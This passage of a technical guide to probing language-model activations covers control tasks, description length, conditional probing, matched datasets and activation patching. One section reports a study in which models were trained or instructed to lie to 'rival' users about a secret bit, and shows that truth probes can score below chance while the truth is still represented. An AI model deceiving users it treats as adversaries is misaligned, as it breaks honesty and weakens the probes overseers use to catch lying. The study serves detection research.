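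The same study found negative selectivity for two grammatical properties, the length of a word's link to its parent in the parse tree and the word's depth in that tree. Both properties depend mostly on context. The control labels depend only on the word's identity, which is easier to read from the residual stream, so the negative values mean only that the control task was easier. Readers can see this when both scores are reported next to their difference.

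### Shuffling within the suspected shortcut

Assigning a random label to each word type makes sense when the probed property belongs to individual words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend the idea to properties of whole sentences. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in a word, omits the control on the grounds that token identity alone gives a probe no basis for counting. That holds if no test word occurs in the probe's training data, but otherwise the probe can memorise facts such as the number of r's in "strawberry".

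In a more general approach, the researcher groups examples by the value of the shortcut she suspects, shuffles the real labels within each group, and trains the control probe on the shuffled labels. The shortcut predicts these labels as well as it predicted the real ones, but shuffling breaks their connection to everything else about the examples. In the anger example, shuffling within each punctuation group changes nothing, because every message ending in "!" is angry. The control probe scores 100% and selectivity is zero, so the researcher can see the leak.

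Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used this approach for a shortcut that doesn't involve words. They had a model reason step by step through a question and saved its activations at each generated token. They then reran the question with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the activations at the last prompt token with the saved ones. A saved state counted as "recovering" if the model then answered correctly. A linear probe predicted this label with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B over 25 tasks.

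The suspected shortcut was position. Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating how far along the chain a state is. The two controls test this differently:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Control with one random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity against that control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
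| Control with real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against that control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Assigning a random label to each position is the counterpart of Hewitt and Liang's control and measures how well the probe can identify positions. The within-position shuffle addresses the researchers' concern much better, because it keeps the actual success rate at every position, so its score of 0.552 estimates what position contributes to the real task. Selectivity against the shuffle was positive for all 50 probes, though barely for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the probe scored 0.524.

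Position therefore explains little of the result, but other shortcuts remain possible. States at the same position in two chains usually belong to different questions and different tokens. For example, one may be on the number that turns out to be the answer and the other on the word "so". Shuffling labels within positions also breaks their link to the token and the question, so both may contribute to the 0.284. Shuffling among states with the same token would test for the token's contribution, and shuffling within each question would test for the question's.

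When every example is a sequence of labels, researchers can shuffle whole sequences instead of single labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for models that track a running state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd. Each input received another input's full label sequence, which kept the mix of labels at each position the same. Over ten permutations and three model seeds, mean control accuracy on this parity task stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored almost 1.000. Averaging over several permutations also reduces the effect of a single unlucky shuffle, which probably caused the odd selectivity figure in the Gemma 3 1B test.

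### Counting the bits it takes to learn a label

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed a hundred examples and the other a hundred thousand. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count this effort by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, they proceed as follows:

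1. They agree on the type of probe, its random seed and its training procedure, and divide the data into blocks.
2. The sender transmits the labels of the first block without any prediction. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
3. Both train the agreed probe on that block. Since they use the same data and seed, they get the same probe.
4. The sender encodes the next block using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and 6.6 bits for 0.01.
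5. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until no labels are left.

If the blocks end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total length is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

The researcher can calculate the message length without sending anything, by training probes on growing parts of the dataset and adding up each probe's loss on the next part. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and they roughly doubled the amount covered at each step until they reached the full dataset, which takes ten probes. A label that the probe learns early adds less to the total from then on, so the total reflects the whole learning curve and not only its end.

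They applied this to the same tagging and control tasks on ELMo, using the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending the roughly 950,000 training labels without predictions would take about 5.2 million bits. Code lengths in the table are in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
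| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the random tags than on the real ones. The probe's only input there is the word, which fully determines the random tag but not always the real one, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The random tags still have a longer code than the real ones, at 302,000 bits, because the probe had to learn them word by word, while real tags follow patterns that carry over from one word to another.

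Code lengths were also more stable than accuracy. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) but lower accuracy with another (97.38% to 97.48%). Code lengths separated the layers clearly for every seed. At layer 0, code length properly separated the real task from the control in all ten probe settings, while accuracy did so in two.

A second method, the variational code, explicitly includes the probe's weights in the code length and removes units that don't shorten the total. At layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Its code lengths were similar to the first method's, but it requires a different kind of probe. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still presents these two codes as the standard choices.

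Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random layers above them. They conclude that the trained model gains at least twice as much from context. This holds for compression ratios, but the results are less consistent when measured in bits saved relative to layer 0. The shares in the last column are calculated from their online code lengths, again in thousands of bits.

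| Label | Layer 0 | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 | Random layer's share of the saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical dependency | 175 | 106 | 74 | 68% |
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 62% |
| Relation between two things | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 58% |
| Type of named entity | 40 | 35 | 27 | 38% |
| Type of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 12% |
| Who did what to whom | 381 | 365 | 212 | 9% |
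| Whether two mentions refer to the same thing | 60 | 65 | 51 | None |

Untrained contextual layers accounted for most of the bits that context saved on parts of speech and dependencies, but for almost none of those it saved on phrase types and semantic roles (who did what to whom). A compression ratio divides by the code length, which magnifies differences between short codes, so it is safer to report the bits as well.

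Like selectivity, description length doesn't detect leakage. A label that depends on the final punctuation mark is about the easiest for a probe to learn, so its code is very short at every layer where the mark is readable. Only comparing that code with the one at layer 0, or with a text classifier's, shows that the model did not have to compute the label.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, point out that the result also depends on how much data the researcher has. If representation A requires 1,000 bits to learn from and then 0.3 bits per label, while B requires 100 bits and then 0.4 per label, B has the shorter code on fewer than 9,000 labels and A on more. Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a target loss instead and measure how hard it is to learn a predictor that reaches it. An easier precaution is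 to compare code lengths only on the same examples and to show the learning curves.

### Conditioning on the baseline

None of these measures corrects for overlap between the layer and the word vectors. A layer may have lost some information the word vectors had and gained some they lacked, and subtracting one score from the other lets the loss cancel the gain. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) solves this by giving the baseline's vector to both the baseline probe and the layer probe.

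Their measure builds on a theory of usable information that Xu and colleagues published in 2020. Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains after seeing $R$ is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\; \mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right]$$

Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ gives to the correct label. Usable information is the amount by which $R$ lowers this uncertainty. Unlike ordinary information, which no layer can add, a layer can create usable information by rearranging what it receives. If $B$ is the baseline's vector and $R$ the vector from a later layer, the two ways to compare them are

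$$\text{difference} = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)$$

$$\text{conditional gain} = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R)$$

To estimate the conditional gain, a researcher trains one probe on $B$ joined to $R$ and another on $B$ joined to a vector of zeros, then subtracts the first probe's held-out loss from the second's. Because both probes receive $B$, $R$ can improve the score without repeating information that $B$ already contains.

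Suppose 100 items have balanced yes/no labels. The word determines the label for 50 of them, and only the context determines it for the other 50. The baseline has one number per item, which is +1 or −1 for the items the word determines and 0 for the rest. A context-only layer has 0 for the items the word determines and +1 or −1 for the rest, so an item's group is always clear.

| Input to the probe | Items settled | Items guessed | Accuracy | Loss per item |
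| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 50 | 50 | 75% | 0.5 bits |
| Context-only layer | 50 | 50 | 75% | 0.5 bits |
| Both | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0 bits |

The loss on a settled item approaches zero as the weights grow, and the loss on a guess between two equally likely labels is one bit, so each probe alone has an average loss of 0.5 bits. Subtracting one score from the other gives zero, as if the layer added nothing. A linear probe on both representations can get every item right by adding the two numbers, so the conditional gain is 0.5 bits.

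The loss also depends on whether the probe can tell which items an input settles. Suppose that each of the probe's two inputs instead shows a random +1 or −1 on the items it cannot settle. A probe given either input alone is still right 75% of the time, but it cannot tell the settled items from the guesses, so its loss rises to 0.81 bits. When the probe has both inputs, they agree half the time, and the label is then certain. When they disagree, the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Accuracy stays at 75%, so the layer again seems to add nothing, but the loss falls from 0.81 to 0.5 bits, a conditional gain of 0.31. Accuracy misses this gain, which is a good reason to measure conditional gains in bits.

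Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo with linear probes and layer 0 as the baseline. The figures are bits per label.

| Label | Difference, layer 1 | Difference, layer 2 | Conditional gain, layer 1 | Conditional gain, layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, finer tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical dependency | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
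| Type of named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

On the finer tags, the plain difference falls by 0.04 bits from ELMo's layer 1 to layer 2, but the conditional gain falls by only 0.01. Most of the apparent decline was word information that the second layer had made harder to read, which resolves the question selectivity left open about these layers. In 12-layer RoBERTa, the plain difference also suggested that part-of-speech information decays in later layers, but the conditional gain showed that the part of it not available at layer 0 persists into much deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning didn't change the trend.

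Subtracting one formula from the other shows what separates the two measures:

$$\text{conditional gain} - \text{difference} = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R)$$

The right-hand side is what the baseline would still add to the layer. It cannot be negative, because a probe given both inputs can ignore one of them. For ELMo's sentiment result at layer 1, however, the conditional gain (0.17) is smaller than the difference (0.18), which is impossible for the true quantities. This error of 0.01 bits is harmless here, but it suggests that the second decimal may not be reliable.

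The conditional gain depends on how well the baseline $B$ captures the input. The layer-0 vector of a chat template's last token is the same for every input, so conditioning on it removes nothing. The average layer-0 vector of the user's text is a better $B$. The researcher can also use a text classifier's predicted log-odds, provided the classifier was not trained on the example it is scoring. Otherwise the baseline predicts better on the training set than on the test set, and the joint probe gives it too much weight.

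The measured gain also depends on the probe family. If $B$ contains only whether the adjective is favourable and $R$ only whether "not" comes before it, the two together determine the sentiment. A linear probe still gains nothing from adding $R$, because the effect of "not" on the label depends on the adjective.

### Choosing a measure

| What the researcher wants to find out | Measure | Main weakness |
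| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the probe could have memorised a label for each word | Selectivity with one random label per word type | Misses properties that similar words share |
| Whether a particular shortcut explains the score | Labels shuffled within groups | Covers only the shortcut that defines the groups |
| How much labelled data the property takes to learn | Description length | Depends on dataset size; very short for leaked labels |
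| What the layer adds to the input | Conditional gain over layer 0 or a text classifier | Depends on the baseline and the probe family |

The conditional gain is the most direct measure of whether a model computed a property. An untrained model may also show a gain over layer 0, so the researcher should also compute the gain for an untrained copy, which is the comparison the step-0 probes provided for accuracy.

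A high baseline limits all of these scores. The conditional gain cannot exceed the uncertainty that the baseline leaves, so a gain of 0.05 bits is large if only 0.06 bits remained and small if 0.9 did. Reporting the remaining uncertainty next to the gain lets readers judge its size. The maximum selectivity also depends on the task. It can't be much above 50 points for a balanced two-way label with shuffled controls, but it can be close to 100 with 45 tags, so comparing selectivity across tasks means little.

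Unequal dimensions bias the conditional gain downwards on small datasets, because the joint probe has twice as many useful inputs as the probe on $B$ and zeros and can overfit more easily. Replacing the zeros with $R$ vectors from other, randomly chosen examples gives both probes the same number of inputs at the same scale, but only the joint probe receives the $R$ vector that belongs to each example. Random projection, which multiplies the activations by a random matrix with fewer columns than rows, can shrink a large representation to the size of a smaller one. Yu and colleagues projected theirs to 64 entries as a separate control. They warn that this tests compression and is not a chance baseline, because the projection keeps part of the original signal.

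As with depth curves, a penalty tuned for a later layer can weaken the probe on $B$ and so inflate the conditional gain. The choice of penalty can affect controls too. Mehrafarin and Konstas gave their control probes the penalty they had chosen for the real ones, which may have lowered the controls' performance a little, though probably not by enough to explain a selectivity of 0.284.

Measures in bits also depend on calibration, meaning how well a probe's stated probabilities match how often it is right. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, one probe picked the right answer out of four 66.0% of the time. Its loss was 1.307 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), slightly worse than the 1.267 nats from ignoring the activations and always predicting the overall answer frequencies, so the estimate of usable information was set to zero. But a predictor that gave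 66% to the probe's choice and split the rest equally would have a loss of about 1.01 nats, provided the accuracy holds up on new questions. At least 0.25 nats were therefore available, but the estimate missed them because the probe's probabilities were badly scaled. Rescaling the probabilities on a separate validation set before computing the loss would have recovered most of that.

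## Building data in which the shortcut fails

The measures in the last section use the researcher's existing dataset, which sometimes can't distinguish the feature she is studying from a shortcut. In the anger example, every angry message ends in an exclamation mark and no other message does, so the labels for anger and final punctuation are identical. A probe trained to detect anger therefore gets the same weights and score as one trained to detect exclamation marks, and no statistic computed on those messages can show which of the two it detects. An angry message that ends in a period can help, because the two labels differ on it.

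### Why a correction cannot replace better data

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines a dataset with this flaw. The dataset has 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deductive, one for inductive and one for abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. A probe trained to identify the benchmark necessarily scored 100% too, because each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark.

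They then tried to remove the effect of format by fitting a regression that predicts each activation vector from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted its predictions and probed what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5% (chance is 33.3%), and they concluded that the separation was "entirely format-driven".

That conclusion doesn't follow. A regression on the benchmark subtracts each benchmark's mean activation, so afterwards all the classes have practically the same mean. With two balanced classes, $n$ examples in total and class means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, the gradient of the logistic loss at $w = 0$ is

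$$\sum_i\left(\tfrac12 - y_i\right)h_i = \frac{n}{4}\left(\mu_0 - \mu_1\right)$$

If the class means are equal, the gradient of the loss is zero at $w = 0$. Because the loss is convex, $w = 0$ is then the best solution, and the probe can only guess. The same happens with three classes, however well Qwen represents types of reasoning. One could equally describe the subtraction as removing the type of reasoning, and claim the same result as proof that the activations contain no trace of format.

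Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may have removed real signal, and they call for benchmarks in which all three types share the same format, number of options and vocabulary. They may well be right about format, since one benchmark offers two options per question and the others four, but this dataset can't confirm it.

Adding a few examples in which the cue and the property disagree may not be enough either. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can give weight to a correlated cue even when the property alone would let it classify every example correctly. Their proof applies to classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches this solution on separable data if it is trained for long enough without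 regularisation.

For example, suppose each activation has two entries, the first for the property and the second for the cue. The positive examples are at (1, 1) and the negative ones at (−1, −1). A probe with weights (1, 0) does not use the cue and gives scores of 1 and −1. Weights of (½, ½) give the same scores with a shorter weight vector, so the margin is about 1.4 times as wide, and training tends toward these weights.

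Now suppose the researcher adds a positive example at (3, −1), where the cue points the wrong way but the property signal is strong. The weights (½, ½) still give it a score of 1, so the probe doesn't change. Only a conflicting example with a weak property signal, such as (1, −1), forces the weights to (1, 0). The researcher therefore needs examples in which the cue points the wrong way and the property signal is weak.

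### From matched lengths to held-out forms

The weakest useful precaution is to match the classes on length and final token. "You lost my parcel again." and "You found my parcel today." both have five words and end in a full stop, so neither feature can reveal which one is angry. The words "lost" and "found" can still reveal it, because matching removes only the cues the researcher anticipated.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, use pairs of sentences that differ very little, such as "These dogs like to jump." and the same sentence with "likes". They read the activations at the final punctuation mark, which has the same layer-0 vector in both sentences. Where the dataset marks the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical, they also probe the token just before it. Neither sentence contains an error up to that point, so a probe that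 succeeds there must be using some other difference between the classes. Their probes at this position scored within three points of probes trained on shuffled labels, short of the lead of at least five points they required to count a probe as successful.

Using the same words in both classes is a much stronger design. "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse" have identical word counts but differ in who did the thanking. Their average layer-0 vectors are also identical, so any probe on that average, even one with hidden layers, gets one of them right and the other wrong. In the negation test on Gemma 3 1B, by contrast, only linear probes were guaranteed to fail. As with number comparison, an untrained model can still encode word order, so the comparison with an untrained copy is still needed.

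The idea goes back to *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016). Every sentence in the experiment contained the word "school", and the classifier had to decide whether the school performed the action or underwent it. Averages of two kinds of word vector scored 48.0% and 48.6%, while the encoder Skip-Thought scored 91.2%. The sentences varied only between active and passive, so simple rules about word order could have been enough to solve the task. For later tests, Ettinger and colleagues proposed sentences such as "the professor that liked the school recommended the researcher", which contains the string "the school recommended" although the professor did the recommending.

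Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, wrote a program that generates such sentences in large numbers. In one task, the classifier received a noun, a verb and a sentence vector, and had to decide whether the noun performed the verb's action. In the other, it had to decide whether a given verb was negated in a sentence with two verbs and one negation. They inserted adverbs, as in "not really helping", so that the negation was not always next to its verb. They trained the classifier on 4,000 examples and tested it on 1,000.

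| Sentence vector | Who performs the action | Which verb is negated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of word vectors | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Autoencoder | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-Thought, reading forwards | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| Skip-Thought, reading in both directions | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| InferSent | 50.1 | 97.2 |

The first row is a check on the data. Because the average ignores word order, a score well above 50% would have meant that the answer could still be predicted from the words alone. This happens with natural text, where Adi and colleagues found in 2016 that averaged vectors scored 70% at deciding which of two words comes first. On the generated sentences, averaged vectors scored 55.0%.

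Passing this check doesn't rule out shortcuts based on word order. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the encoders solved the negation task by linking "not" to the next verb, regardless of the words in between. That would also explain the low score of the bidirectional version of Skip-Thought, because half of its vector comes from a backward pass that processes the verb before the negation. The scores near 99% therefore show that an encoder tracks word order, but not that it identifies which verb is negated.

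If the researcher suspects a particular cue, she can cross it with the property. Suppose she wants to detect requests for medical advice and worries that the probe only notices the word "doctor". She writes equal numbers of four kinds of message:

| | Mentions a doctor | Does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for advice | "My doctor is away. Can I take two of these?" | "Can I take two of these?" |
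| Does not ask | "My doctor is moving to Leeds." | "My cousin is moving to Leeds." |

"Doctor" now predicts the label no better than chance. Crossing only the test set, as Choo and colleagues did with their misleadingly worded queries, shows how far the probe depended on the cue. Crossing the training set as well makes the probe more likely to learn something else.

The strictest test holds out whole surface forms. A probe for requests might train on questions ("Could you open the window?") and commands ("Open the window.") and be tested on hints ("It's getting stuffy in here."). This can catch cues nobody listed, if they don't carry over to the new form. Holding out single words is usually too weak. The 2016 study by Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether a sentence mentioned a human being, using only nouns absent from the training sentences, and averaged GloVe vectors still scored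 99.9%. In 2018 they matched the words and also held out combinations of nouns and verbs for the first task and certain adverbs for the second.

### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the data themselves can make a truth probe score below chance on a model trained to deceive. Such a score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

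The prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and both the letters and their meanings change at random from trial to trial. If the flag is 1 and the code is L for 0 and K for 1, the labels are:

| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
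| --- | --- | --- |
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

The random code separates the answer from the symbol that expresses it, so a probe can't find the answer just by detecting which letter the model is about to write. But when only allies ask, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Based on its training data alone, a probe trained on ally trials could equally be called a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe.

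On rival trials the two names lead to opposite scores. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one whose true bit is 0. Counting ties as one half, its AUROC as a truth probe is

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac12 P(s_1 = s_0)$$

A rival trial with a true bit of 1 has a prescribed answer of 0, and the other way round. Scoring the same probe on the prescribed answer therefore swaps the two classes:

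$$A_{\text{answer}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac12 P(s_1 = s_0)$$

The two AUROCs sum to $P(s_1 > s_0) + P(s_0 > s_1) + P(s_1 = s_0) = 1$, because exactly one of these three cases must occur. So a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.1 is also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.9. This holds for any model because it follows from the labels alone.

Jayabahu then trained a second kind of probe on ally and rival trials together, using the true bit as the label. These are the final-layer AUROCs for the true bit on held-out rival trials:

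| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on ally trials only | Trained on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, changed training settings | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, original settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

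The first row is an average over three training runs. The ally-only probe scored below chance because it ranked almost every rival trial backwards. The model's activations still contained the truth, since a linear probe on them could rank those trials perfectly.

The last two models had not learned the game. Each gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so its answer was false about half the time. Their ally-only probes mostly ranked the rival trials in the right order, so a probe trained on ambiguous data can rank new trials in either the right order or the reverse.

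Validating a probe on more ally trials doesn't show how it will do on rival trials. In a version of the game without the letter code, Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained under the prompt being tested and one under a reference prompt. Both got every held-out ally trial right. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 isn't entirely fair, because the mixed probe had 700 training examples and the ally-only probe about 350. Jayabahu did not compare them at equal sizes, and so does not claim that separating the labels explains the whole gain. Size alone seems unlikely to explain an almost perfectly reversed ranking, since another 350 ally trials would have had the same ambiguous labels. Training the mixed probe on 350 examples would be an easy way to check.

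Reversing the ally-only probe's scores would give 0.994 on rival trials, but it would also reverse the probe's ranking of ally trials. The mixed probe is supposed to work for both kinds of trial. The results don't establish that it does, because Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's scores on held-out ally trials.

### A bit that the model has to work out

A probe may be able to recover the true bit from the final layer even if the model computed nothing, because the prompt states the bit. In the example above, the instructions for the code mention 0 and 1 once each, and the statement about the flag adds a second 1. A classifier that counts the digit "1" would recover the bit perfectly from the text (though not with scikit-learn's default settings). On Gemma, the mixed probe already scored 1.000 at layer 4. According to Jayabahu, the most important limitation of the result is that the probe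 may be detecting a copy of the input that survived to the last layer.

To test this, he replaced the stated bit with a comparison. One prompt says that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the overflow bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is therefore 0. Changing "fewer" to "more" flips it, and so does swapping the two numbers. Across the dataset, neither the order of the numbers nor the wording of the rule predicts the bit on its own. As with adjectives and negation, a linear probe can't get the label by adding the two together.

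On a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. Separate probes identified the order of the numbers and the wording of the rule perfectly at layers 8 and 16. Those layers therefore contained the information needed for the answer, but the answer itself wasn't yet linearly decodable, which is good evidence that the first probe did not read a copied token.

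A further control used less careful training data, which contained only the "more" rule, so the bit depended only on which number was larger. A probe trained on this data reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 8. When Jayabahu tested it on prompts with the opposite rule, its AUROC fell to 0.000 at layers 16 and 20. At layer 28 it was 0.939, even though the training data had never distinguished the larger number from the true bit.

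He also held out surface forms. The four prompt templates describe different situations in different words, and a probe trained on two of them scored 0.984 on the other two at layer 28, compared with 1.000 on new prompts from the templates it was trained on. At layer 24 the score dropped much more, by 0.22, so the layer where a bit becomes decodable may differ from the layer where its representation carries over to new wording.

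These results don't resolve the original worry about the main experiment. Three attempts to reward-train a model to deceive rivals about an inferred bit failed. In one run, the instructed Gemma lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered 73.3% of ally trials correctly, and the ally-only probe's AUROC fell no lower than 0.374. So no model both deceived reliably about an inferred bit and fully reversed the probe.

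The stated and inferred bits also don't seem to share a representation. A mixed probe trained on stated bits dropped to as low as 0.282 on inferred ones, while a newly trained probe reached 1.000 by layer 24. The 1.000 in the main experiment is therefore best read as evidence that the stated bit remained readable, which is enough to answer the claim that the model had lost it. Even for the inferred bit, the design rules out only simple sums of the two ingredients. Running the test on an untrained copy of Gemma would show whether random layers can combine the two well enough for a linear probe to read the result.

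### What the controls cost

Controlled data are artificial. The 2018 tasks by Ettinger and colleagues used only 14 target nouns and verbs, chosen so that any of the people could perform any of the actions, and the sentences had at most one relative clause. In 2016 they had defended odd sentences by arguing that people understand "blue giraffes interrogate the apple" without having heard it before, and that a model can't have memorised it. That is a good argument when an encoder succeeds, but when one fails, as InferSent did on the first task, the cause may be a missing ability or an unfamiliar kind of sentence. Jayabahu's game has a similar limit, since every answer is a single letter and lies in real conversations are much longer.

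Natural examples avoid this problem, but those on which the cue and the label disagree may be too rare. If the two agree on a share $\gamma$ of natural examples, finding $m$ disagreements takes about $m/(1-\gamma)$ examples. Jayabahu uses this formula to plan such tests. Finding 25 disagreements takes about 500 examples at 95% agreement and 2,500 at 99%.

Matching on many features at once is also difficult. To probe for word categories in Pythia's output matrix, He et al. built control categories that matched the real ones on six features, including frequency, length and capitalisation. Three levels per feature would give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, far more than a category of a few dozen words can fill. Where no suitable word existed, they had to relax the match, which makes the cue available again for the words that are hardest to match.

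Rewriting examples to remove one cue often adds another. For example, a language model asked to remove the exclamation marks from angry messages may return "I am writing to express my frustration", and the probe can then detect the formal style. Rewriting both classes with the same instructions reduces this risk, and rerunning the text classifier on the new data may reveal any remaining cues.

Held-out wordings can also share a cue with the training wordings. Jayabahu trained probes to tell whether Gemma had received an honest or a deceptive instruction, using five wordings of each. Four of the wordings used contrasts such as "truth" and "falsehood", while the fifth avoided them. At layer 8, probes trained on one of the four had a mean AUROC of 0.948 when tested on another of the four, but 0.497 when tested on the fifth. If the study had included only the first four wordings, the probes would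 have passed the held-out test at that layer. At layer 24, a probe trained on all four scored 0.991 on the fifth.

The hardest problem to avoid when matching data is that a cue may be part of the property. People express anger partly through exclamation marks and swearing. A dataset that matches angry and calm messages on both contains only restrained anger, and a probe that fails on it may still detect most of the anger people actually express. Li and Kim face this problem with grammaticality, because ungrammatical sentences are usually also improbable, and linguists disagree about whether the two can be fully separated. A researcher who matches sentences on probability is testing only for whatever part of grammaticality is independent of it. Reporting scores on both the natural and the matched data shows how much of the probe's performance depends on the cue, and readers can then judge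 whether the cue belongs to the property.

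## Testing whether the signal is computed and used

Suppose a researcher has trained a linear probe to tell from a language model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She tests it on pairs of unfinished sentences such as these:

- "The guards near the pilot probably" (the next word should be "are")
- "The pilot near the guards probably" (the next word should be "is")

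Both sentences contain the same words and end in the same word, so a layer-0 probe on the average of the token embeddings or on the last token can't tell them apart. At layer 20, a probe on the last token classifies nearly every sentence correctly, but the same probe on an untrained copy of the model does not. The trained layers have therefore made subject number decodable. She still doesn't know which components did this, or whether the choice between "is" and "are" depends on it. To find out, she has to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

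### Three ways to intervene

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the "guards" sentence (the source) and saves its activations. She then runs the "pilot" sentence (the target), but replaces the vector at one layer and position with the saved one. Let $m$ be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The effect of the patch is

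$$r = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{target}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it moved the verb choice all the way to that of the source.

To find the components that made subject number readable, she patches the output of one attention or feed-forward module at a time and measures the effect on the probe's score at layer 20 instead of on the verb. Modules with a large effect helped to write the signal. A small effect is harder to interpret, because two attention heads may supply the same information and either one may be enough.

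Some patches are bound to succeed. If two sentences differ only in "guard" and "guards", patching the layer-0 vector of that word is the same as typing the other word, so $r$ is exactly 1. It is also 1 if she patches the last token's whole vector after the final layer, because nothing else determines the next word. *Refit the Probe* reports a recovery of 1.000 for such a patch and treats it only as a check on the code. A whole vector also carries much more than subject number. Barez and colleagues describe a narrower patch that replaces only the part the probe reads. With $\hat w$ as the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, it is

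$$h' = h + \left(\hat w^\top h_{\text{source}} - \hat w^\top h\right)\hat w$$

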